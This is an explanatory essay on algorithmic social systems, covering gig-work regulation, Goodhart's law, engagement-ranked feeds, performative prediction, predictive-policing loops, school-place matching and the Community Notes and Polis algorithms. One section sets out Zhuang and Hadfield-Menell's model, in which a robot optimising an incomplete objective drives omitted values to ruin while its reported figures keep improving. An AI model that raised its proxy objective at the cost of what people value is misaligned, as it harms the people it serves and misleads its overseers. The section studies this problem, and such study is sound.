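- **Human decisions.** Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also ask for human review of other significant decisions and contest them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports.
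- **Consultation.** Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change these systems, and must give workers a private channel in which to talk to one another.
- **Assessment.** They must assess the risks to workers' data, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025).

The duty to consult best suits a learning system, because an explanation given in January may be out of date by June if the software has changed how it allocates jobs. But the directive does not define how large a change must be to count as substantial. A system that adjusts itself a little every day could change a great deal without any single change seeming large enough to require consultation.

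Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted three, without Lithuania, and had found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive.

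The count is a poor measure of how well each country protects its workers. Spain missed the deadline but has had its own presumption of employment since 2021, as Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes. Estonia met the deadline with a version that pleased the platforms. In July, Bolt told the Estonian business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti that the drivers it calls partners would remain independent service providers. The Estonian bill did more to regulate the software than to change employment status, since it required a person to take part in any decision to dismiss a worker, block an account or restrict payments.

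### What carries over to a public body

The closest match is a public body that manages its own staff this way, such as a city that uses software to assign visits to home carers. The carers would face the same risks of unexplained penalties and wrongful suspension, but hourly pay would mostly eliminate unpaid waiting.

The same loop could easily be applied to citizens, for example in an employment office. Software could send a jobseeker vacancies, log applications, collect employers' ratings and count refusals. It could then adjust the payment and stop it for anyone whose score fell too low. Every row of the table above would have an equivalent. The jobseeker has only one employment office, whereas drivers can sometimes switch apps, and the Estonian bill let them work for rival platforms at the same time.

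An employment office also has more duties to the people it deals with than a taxi app does. It has to serve everyone who qualifies, while a platform can drop customers and workers it finds unprofitable. It generally needs a legal ground for stopping a payment, and has to give the claimant reasons and a chance to answer. Equal treatment would limit the pay step most of all. A platform may learn that one driver will accept 9 euros for a trip while another holds out for 12, but a benefits office that learned how little each claimant would accept, and paid accordingly, would be breaking the law.

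The Platform Work Directive would not help the jobseeker. Under the definition Littler sets out, it covers services that organise paid work at a customer's request, which leaves out claimants, pupils and taxpayers. The GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions does cover public bodies, but it lets a state authorise such decisions by law if the law includes safeguards. The Uber case also shows the risk of relying on that restriction alone. The restriction has applied since 2018, and the fine came eight years later, long after the drivers had lost their income.

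An employment office could still use the part of the system that works best, matching many jobseekers to many vacancies at once. This could save time, as it does with cars and passengers, and it doesn't require employers' star ratings, a count of refusals or automatic penalties. The office could let software suggest vacancies without learning from refusals, while caseworkers decide on payments. The office would lose some information about what people will accept, but jobseekers could turn down an unsuitable job without wondering how that would affect their score.

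## What goes wrong when a public aim becomes a target?

Software can only pursue an aim that someone has turned into a number. A school that wants its students to learn measures their test scores, and a police force that wants safety counts recorded crimes. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the aim. A system that acts on a proxy can fail even when its software works as designed. It may raise the number at the expense of the aim, change the behaviour it is meant to predict, or collect data that only confirm its earlier decisions.

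### When the score rises and learning falls

Suppose a pupil has ten hours to prepare for a test. She spends *a* hours learning the subject and *b* hours practising test tricks, such as spotting which multiple-choice answers are usually wrong. An hour of tricks adds twice as much to her score as an hour of learning:

score = *a* + 2*b*, where *a* + *b* = 10.

If she spends all ten hours learning, she scores 10. Each hour she moves from learning to tricks loses her one point and gains her two, so her score is highest, at 20, when she spends no time learning.

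Before anything depended on the test, it could have looked like a perfect measure, because the score equals the hours of learning among pupils who know no tricks. The score stops measuring learning once pupils have a reason to raise it by other means. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

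The damage depends on how easily people can raise the number without serving the aim. If an hour of tricks added only half a point, the pupil would ignore them. If each extra hour of tricks added less than the last, so that *a* hours of learning and *b* hours of tricks gave a score of *a* + 4√*b*, her best plan would be six hours of learning and four of tricks, for a score of 14, and she would lose only some of her learning.

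The pupil's test does at least reward learning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examined objectives that leave out something people value altogether. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and so does the objective for each attribute it mentions.
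- Resources are limited, so the robot cannot increase everything at once.
- The robot keeps going until it has raised its objective as far as possible.
- Moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one attribute that the objective omits can fall very low.

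Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the robot uses to increase it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The software's objective includes only revenue and quality, because they are easier to measure. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that none of the four quantities can fall below zero.

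| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who evaluated the system midway would report success and might reasonably recommend continuing.

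The loss in the table is limited because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Many public aims have a similar floor, and few institutions pursue a single number indefinitely, so the theorem does not imply that every school that sets a target will be ruined. It does show that early improvement is poor evidence that a system is safe to leave running. The theorem does not cover the pupil's test, where the score includes learning but also rewards something worthless.

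### What people click and what they say they want

Social media provides the most direct evidence of how a proxy works in practice. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement (clicks, replies, reposts and viewing time), which they treat as a sign of what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking users.

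In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. The ranking's choices also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that watched only time spent would have missed that users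 liked its political selection less.

Ranking by what users say they want does not fully solve the problem. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking the ten tweets each user had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. If the aim is a public that understands its opponents, stated preferences are also a flawed proxy. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with more material might do better.

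A later experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, found a similar effect on content. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), researchers randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a feed of the newest posts, one ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The third feed made toxic posts and very frequent posters less prominent. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

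It is less clear how much these changes in content affect people. The engagement feed on Bluesky made users see their network as more hostile to the other party but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Moving hostile and antidemocratic political posts down made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and showing more of them made people feel 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects were only just distinguishable from zero. Neither change significantly affected how much people used X.

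The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such effects last. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Unlike the Bluesky users, people also reported slightly worse experiences. One ranking added reliable news to people's feeds to increase their knowledge of current events. It had no measurable effect on their knowledge but reduced polarization.

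Engagement ranking clearly changes what people see, but its effects on their feelings are small over weeks or months. The alternatives also reduce use of the platforms little, if at all. These experiments could not show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, which would give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that this would reduce polarization further, which is plausible but untested.

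### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts. A prediction is performative when acting on it, or just publishing it, changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and his colleagues, sets out the mathematics of such predictions. Perdomo later led the study of Wisconsin's dropout predictions.

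Take a hospital that publishes a forecast of the wait in its emergency department. When the forecast is long, some patients go elsewhere, so the actual wait is shorter. Each extra minute in the forecast might reduce the wait by half a minute:

actual wait = 120 − 0.5 × forecast.

The hospital updates its forecast each week to match the wait it has just observed. A forecast of 80 minutes produces a wait of 80 minutes, so the hospital has no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, meaning a model that best fits the data it produces.

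Whether updating leads to the stable point depends on how strongly people respond, as it did with drivers in the traffic scheme. When each extra minute in the forecast reduces the wait by half a minute, the error halves every week. If each extra minute reduced the wait by 1.2 minutes, the error would grow by a fifth every week, even with more data about last week.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Let ε measure how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the penalty for prediction errors that training tries to minimise. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves around the best model, and β how quickly its slope can change as the data or the model change. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

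ε < γ/β.

In the hospital example, γ and β are equal when the loss is squared error, so each extra minute in the forecast must change the wait by less than a minute.

A stable point can still be a bad result. A lender might charge borrowers more interest when its model predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest might cause defaults. If the default rate, in per cent, is 4 + 0.6 × the predicted rate, retraining leads to a prediction of 10 per cent, and 10 per cent of borrowers default. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, although the lender's response to its own prediction causes six of the ten percentage points. An employment office could create the same pattern by refusing training to jobseekers predicted to stay unemployed.

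Perdomo and colleagues supported their theorem only with simulations of credit scoring. A field experiment on X gives some evidence that an algorithm can change the people it later learns from. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Their feelings towards the two parties did not measurably change.

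Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow, even after it was off. A public body that tried a similar system and then withdrew it might also fail to restore the original situation.

The experiment covers only half of the loop, because it did not examine how X's software learned from the users' new choices. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model both halves and argue that ranking by popularity can feed misinformation and polarization, but their result is theoretical. A prediction can also have little influence on the outcome it predicts. In Wisconsin, a higher-risk label may have had no effect on whether a pupil graduated. If so, a model retrained on those pupils would have learned from data that its labels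 had barely changed.

### Why publishing a formula invites gaming

People may also change their behaviour to get a better result from the software. Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed this as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An institution announces its rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then alters the facts that the rule uses if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense of altering them.

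A hypothetical city pays 3,000 euros to each firm that scores at least 50 for good employment practice. A firm can raise its score for 200 euros a point through paperwork that changes nothing for its workers. The payment covers the cost of 15 points, so any firm that deserves at least 35 can qualify without losing money.

The city could respond by raising the threshold to 65. Only firms that deserve a score of at least 50 can now reach it, so the money goes to the intended firms again. But a firm that deserves exactly 50 has to spend the full value of the grant on paperwork to get it. Honest firms bear this expense because other firms game their scores.

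The new threshold works even less well if some firms can game the score more cheaply than others. A large firm with its own compliance staff might pay only 100 euros a point. If it deserved 35 points, it could buy another 30 and qualify, while a small firm that deserved 49 would have to spend 3,200 euros and would give up.

Keeping the formula secret would only partly help, because large firms and consultants can work out much of it by comparing many applications. It is better to choose measures that people can improve most easily by doing what the city wants, like the trip count in the traffic scheme. Wage payments that the tax office can verify are harder to fake than a written policy on fair pay. Publishing the formula then does some good, because firms can see what they need to do.

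### Records that confirm themselves

Police forces can create a feedback loop without anyone gaming the system. For example, two districts might have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 51 crimes in district A and 49 in district B. Each week, the police use these records to decide where to send ten patrols, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes.

| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
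|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51 | 49 | 51% |
| After 50 weeks, patrols shared in proportion to records | 306 | 294 | 51% |
| After 50 weeks, all patrols sent where records are higher | 551 | 49 | 92% |

If the police divide patrols in proportion to the records, the original error never disappears, even after 500 new observations. If they send every patrol to the apparent hot spot, a difference of two records grows to more than 500. The new records from district A are all accurate, but they aren't evidence about the difference between the districts, because the police looked in only one.

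Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied a version that includes chance in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They represented the records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, send a patrol to the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, the urn can settle at almost any mixture, depending largely on early luck. If one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually receives nearly all the patrols.

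Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less weight to crimes found where the police already look most often. With two districts, the software keeps each record of a crime in one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose district A gets 80 of 100 patrols, district B gets 20, and half the patrols in each district find a crime. The police find 40 crimes in A and 10 in B. On average, the software keeps a fifth of the records from A and four-fifths of those from B, which leaves eight from each and matches the districts' equal crime rates.

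This works only if some patrols still go to both districts and a patrol is equally likely to find and record a given offence in either. If officers search more people in district A, or give warnings in B for conduct that leads to an arrest in A, the corrected records will still mislead.

The evidence for runaway loops comes mostly from simulations. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published algorithm from the company PredPol to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to poorer areas with many Black residents, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. Drug offences are a hard case because the police discover most of them. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, which gives the software some information that does not depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues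 found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it.

In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared days when officers received predictions from an algorithm with days when they received them from a human analyst. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The trial suggests that the algorithm was no worse than existing practice in this respect, but because the analysts also used crime records, it does not show that either was free of the loop.

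### What might happen if scores were joined?

A government that built many scoring systems might be tempted to connect them. People might avoid friends with low scores. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also warned that low scores might limit people's opportunities so much that they could never raise their scores, while a small elite held the top positions. Scores might also swing suddenly, as share prices do in a market crash. All these warnings are hypotheses.

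The more strongly scores are connected, the more a single loss grows. Suppose a woman has one score for employability and another for credit, and losing her job takes 10 points off the first. If the scores are separate, the total loss is 10. If each score also falls by half of what the other has lost, the losses feed back and add up to 20. If the fraction is nine-tenths, they add up to 100. If each score falls by as much as the other has lost, both keep falling until they reach the bottom of the scale.

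Some of these connections already exist. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that American employers and landlords can ask for credit checks, so a person in debt may find it harder to get a job and repay what they owe. They also cite Gigerenzer's remark that a person's Schufa score in Germany could fall because their neighbours had bad credit. These examples make the warning about stigma and blocked opportunities more credible, but they don't show how often a downward spiral follows.

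The evidence for sudden instability is an analogy with financial markets. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading systems reacted to one another. Most public records change over weeks, often only with an official's approval. The analogy would be much closer if several agencies let their software update scores automatically based on one another's scores.

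### Don't human offices do the same?

Human institutions pursued bad targets long before they had software that learns. Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the example of academic publishing, where judging researchers by the number of their papers has led many to put quantity before quality. University rankings, which use a fixed formula, have had similar effects. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of an AI system with someone drafting a contract. Neither can write down everything that matters, so both must rely on an incomplete statement of what they want.

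This reply is right about the origin of the problem. An agency that already rewards the wrong thing will not necessarily do worse by using software, and the Los Angeles trial is a reminder to compare an algorithm with the practice it replaces. But people given a bad target often do not pursue it fully. A teacher under pressure to raise test scores may still spend an afternoon on a novel, because she knows what the scores are for. Software given the same target has no such restraint unless its designers build one in.

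Speed leaves people less time to notice a mistake. A school might take several years to discover which kinds of test practice raise scores most, which would give parents time to object. A learning platform can try many exercises on thousands of pupils in a week and switch to the ones that raise scores most.

Using the same software in every office removes differences that help reveal mistakes. If one of 50 employment offices misunderstands a target, its results will probably look odd next to the other 49. But if all 50 use the same software, they will make the same mistake, and there will be no normal office to compare them with.

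Automatic adjustment can also undo people's attempts to cope with a bad rule. Once staff learn that a fixed form treats seasonal workers unfairly, they can find a way around it. But a system that keeps retraining may train on their workaround and change the rule. Staff then have to keep working out what the current rule is and what is wrong with it.

The same features can make software easier to correct. A change to a central system can reach every office overnight, whereas retraining thousands of officials takes months. Institutions can also use software to test a rule on randomly chosen groups, as in the feed experiments, and few human bureaucracies have tested their own targets as carefully.

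Better measurement can help most with police records, because crime surveys of residents do not depend on where patrols go. A school can likewise check a platform's scores against an exam the platform has had no access to. But if the school rewards the platform for the exam results, those results become a target too, and the school will eventually need another check.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies for omitted aims can work in their model. The robot can keep every omitted attribute at its present level, or the person can keep revising the objective. The first remedy is difficult in practice because the designers may not know what they have left out. Revision is more realistic, but the guarantee of improvement covers only small changes and assumes that the robot gives up an omitted attribute only when this helps its objective. The person also has to choose the attributes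 that matter most at the time. In the recommender example, someone would have to notice that diversity and well-being are falling while the reported figures are still improving, and add them to the objective around the midway point.

Measurement helps least with performative predictions, because their effect on people is real and not an error in the data. An agency can estimate this effect by leaving a random group out of the system and comparing outcomes. That is easy to justify for a traffic forecast, but much harder when the agency uses the prediction to decide who gets a training place, because the group left out would include some of the people it believes need one most.

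## Can such a machine be built to serve a public goal?

Designers have built such machines for a few narrow tasks, but nobody has a general method. Cristianini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that turning a desired collective result into incentives for participants is still largely an open problem. For example, the managers of a social network may want users to post less outrageous content, but no known method gives them rules that would reliably achieve this. Mechanism design, which works backwards from the desired result to the rules, is the exception, but it has solved only special cases such as auctions.

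In an eBay auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only slightly more than the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth 100 euros to a bidder and her best rival bids 80. She pays about 80 whether she bids 90 or 100, and if she bids 75 she loses the lamp. Because she can't lower the price by hiding what she would pay, she may as well bid the full 100.

A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s helps explain why such successes are rare. It covers voting rules that pick one of three or more options for everybody, where any option can win and people may rank the options in any order. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking under such a rule, then one person's ranking decides every result. The theorem doesn't apply to auctions, because bidders pay money, or to school places, because each family is assumed to care only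 about its own child's place. A city that has to choose one transport plan for everyone usually can't rely on payments or on a similar assumption.

### School places

Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign places by a published procedure. Each school also has a priority order for pupils, based on factors such as whether they have a sibling there or live nearby.

In one example, three pupils apply to three schools with one place each. Pupils 1 and 2 rank the schools A, B, C, and pupil 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A gives priority to pupil 1, then 2, then 3. School B gives priority to pupil 2, then 3, then 1. School C takes whoever is left.

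Under immediate acceptance, each school permanently fills its places with the pupils who ranked it first, and only then considers second choices. Pupils 1 and 2 apply to A, which takes pupil 1. Pupil 3 applies to B and gets in. Pupil 2 then tries B, where she has the highest priority, but the place is already taken, so she ends up at C. If she had pretended that B was her first choice, she would have got in.

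Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, makes every acceptance provisional until the end. The first round looks the same, with pupil 1 at A and pupil 3 at B. When pupil 2 then applies to B, the school accepts her and releases pupil 3, who has lower priority. Pupil 3 applies to A, is rejected because pupil 1 has higher priority there, and goes to C, while pupil 2 keeps her place at B, having ranked the schools truthfully.

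| | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, everyone honest | A | C | B |
| Immediate acceptance, pupil 2 puts B first | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | A | B | C |

More generally, if families can list as many schools as they like, no pupil can do better under deferred acceptance by misreporting her preferences, because a pupil who asks for a popular school first keeps her priority at the next one on her list.

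Boston used immediate acceptance until 2005. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez criticised the procedure in 2003 and then studied the city's records with Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth. Some parents knew very well how to rank schools strategically, and one parents' group met to discuss tactics, such as pairing a popular first choice with a safe second one. Other families apparently did not know that strategy mattered. In the 2001–02 records, about a fifth of pupils had put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and more than a quarter of those pupils received no place at any school they had listed. The superintendent recommended deferred acceptance, arguing that it would protect families who strategised badly or not at all, and the school committee adopted it.

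The new procedure could not create another place at a good school. In the example, one pupil goes to C under either rule, and the change only means that it is pupil 3 instead of pupil 2. Deferred acceptance can also leave pupils with places they would like to swap. If pupil 1 had preferred B to A, the procedure would still have put him at A and pupil 2 at B, although both would have preferred to swap. It rules out the swap because pupil 3 also wants B and has higher priority there than pupil 1. A city therefore has to choose between respecting every priority and giving pupils the best places it can.

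Even with a good procedure, a city can misunderstand its own policy. Boston reserved half of each school's places for children who lived within walking distance. Umut Dur and colleagues later showed that the reservation had almost no effect, because the software filled the reserved half first. Those places went to the local children with the best lottery numbers, so the remaining local children had to compete for the other half with poor numbers. The city dropped the walking-distance priority in 2013.

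School assignment is a social machine but not an autonomous one, because it applies a fixed rule and does not learn from year to year. This is partly why economists can prove results about it.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, learns from its participants. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees. Community Notes passes all three tests for an autonomous social machine because the volunteers' ratings are part of how it works, the software selects notes in pursuit of a goal, and no volunteer controls the outcome.

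It began in January 2021 as a Twitter project called Birdwatch, which at first showed a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were favourable. A group that voted together could exploit that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they designed at Twitter. It is a bridging algorithm, meaning one that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The software predicts each rating, on a scale where 1 is helpful and 0 is not helpful, as

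predicted rating = μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>.

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the leniency of this particular rater.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
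- *i*<sub>n</sub> is whatever helpfulness the note has left after the other terms have explained what they can.

X uses only the last number, *i*<sub>n</sub>, to decide a note's status. It shows the note if *i*<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if *i*<sub>n</sub> is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same equation and thresholds for the core of the current system.

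The software has no data on the raters' politics. It looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on *i*<sub>u</sub> and *i*<sub>n</sub> as on the viewpoints, so the software credits a note with general helpfulness only if shared viewpoints can't account for its good ratings.

In an invented example, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). With enough ratings for a close fit, three notes would score roughly as follows.

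| Ratings | Note's viewpoint, *f*<sub>n</sub> | Helpfulness, *i*<sub>n</sub> | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on both sides says helpful | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 90 on the left say helpful, 10 on the right say not helpful | −0.50 | 0 | No |
| Only people on the left rate it, and all say helpful | −0.42 | 0.08 | No |

The note in the middle row has 90 per cent approval and would have passed the old rule. Under the new one, the viewpoint term accounts for the whole pattern and leaves nothing for *i*<sub>n</sub>. In the bottom row, *i*<sub>n</sub> and the viewpoint term must add up to the missing 0.5, and the uneven penalty puts five-sixths of it in the viewpoint term. The note could still pass later if people on the right also found it helpful.

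Wojcik and colleagues tested the design on Twitter users who were not contributors. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule. The team used the same survey to pick the algorithm, which may have inflated its result. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26 per cent. In the December survey, Democrats and Republicans both found the algorithm's notes more helpful than the alternatives, Democrats by about 3 percentage points and Republicans by about 10.

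### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least about COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97 per cent of notes on that subject entirely accurate, and an estimate that reposts fall by 46 per cent once a post carries a note. But the algorithm measures agreement, not truth, so it works as a fact-checker only as long as people who disagree politically are more likely to agree on something true than on something false. That is plausible for a misdated photograph, but less so for a mistake that both sides share.

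Speed and coverage are much weaker. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5 per cent were published, on average 65.7 hours after the post. A few very late notes can raise this average. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports medians for health posts of 10.4 hours until somebody wrote a note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. Even that is slow for a post that spreads within a day, and 87.9 per cent of the health notes never got a verdict.

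X has since opened note writing to AI, but human raters still decide which notes are shown. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes rated helpful each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of all helpful notes. On posts where both it and someone else had proposed a note, it was first 60 per cent of the time. These figures come from the operator, but an independent field test also suggests that AI notes are good. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated its notes more favourably than human notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right. However, 13 per cent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared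 with 18 per cent of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this at least partly to timing, because X's rules let the AI see a post only after several users had flagged it, and later notes collect fewer ratings.

More notes do not help much if too few people rate them. In February 2026 X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the suggestions improved the notes, but that these notes still reached helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The same shortage affects notes in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, calculate that if Greek notes received as many ratings as others, their publication rate would rise from 7.76 to 11.68 per cent,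 slightly above the global rate.

SpaceXAI's AI note writer saves volunteers' ratings by skipping posts that seem unlikely to end up with a helpful note. Its filter discards 83 per cent of the largest feed of candidate posts. Before filtering, that feed contains 73.4 per cent of the posts on which human volunteers published a note. Afterwards it contains 55.8 per cent, so the filter removes about a quarter of the noted posts in the feed. This is a sensible use of scarce volunteers, but it also directs the writer to posts where agreement is likely, which may not be the most harmful ones. The writer now also trains on helpfulness ratings, which are themselves a proxy for how helpful a note is.

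### Limits of the bridging rule

Another weakness is that the model places viewpoints on a single scale. In 2022, a second scale added little to the model's predictions, so the designers left it out. Andreou and Sirivianos find that raters now disagree along at least two lines. Among heavily rated notes that barely divide people politically, the share that X publishes falls from 71.5 to 11.7 per cent as disagreement along the second line grows. A note can therefore satisfy both left and right and still go unpublished because it divides people in a way the model does not represent.

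A published note can later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that later ratings from people with dissimilar viewpoints lower the scores of notes that disappear. The ratings alone do not show whether the system is correcting one-sided early ratings or partisans are removing notes they dislike.

The defence against bad raters also removes people who are often in the minority. In the 2022 design, the software ignored anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66 per cent of the time. This test and a similar one for note writers removed roughly half the raters. The tests keep out vandals, but the raters who remain are partly selected for agreeing with the consensus.

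The system can only cast doubt on posts. Volunteers may write a note saying that a post is accurate, but according to *Fact-check?* (2026), such a note cannot receive the helpful status it needs to appear. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether the post is accurate, whether raters disagreed or whether nobody checked it.

Other companies have still copied the idea. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a version for its own platforms that also requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree. A note adds information and leaves the post in place, so a mistaken note does fairly little harm.

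### Finding common ground in a consultation

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, applies similar mathematics to opinions about policy. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which keeps arguments from developing. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights statements that have strong support in every group.

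Polis scores a statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees with it and multiplying those shares together. Suppose that, of two equal-sized groups, 95 per cent of the first and 45 per cent of the second agree with one statement, while 70 per cent of each agree with another. Average support is the same for both statements, but the first scores 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43 and the second 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Unlike Community Notes, Polis has to sort people into separate groups before it can measure agreement between them.

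Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult the public on Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company formed separate groups, but both backed requirements such as proper insurance, and the rules the government adopted the next year reflected some of this agreement. In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the statements won at least 80 per cent agreement.

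Agreement on that scale is encouraging in a divided country, but it partly reflects what people were asked. People can all want better roads and more doctors while disagreeing about the taxes to pay for them, and a list of popular statements does not have to fit within a budget. The participants also volunteered, so they may not have been typical of the county.

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes the common position itself. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. It works with small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

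1. Each member writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
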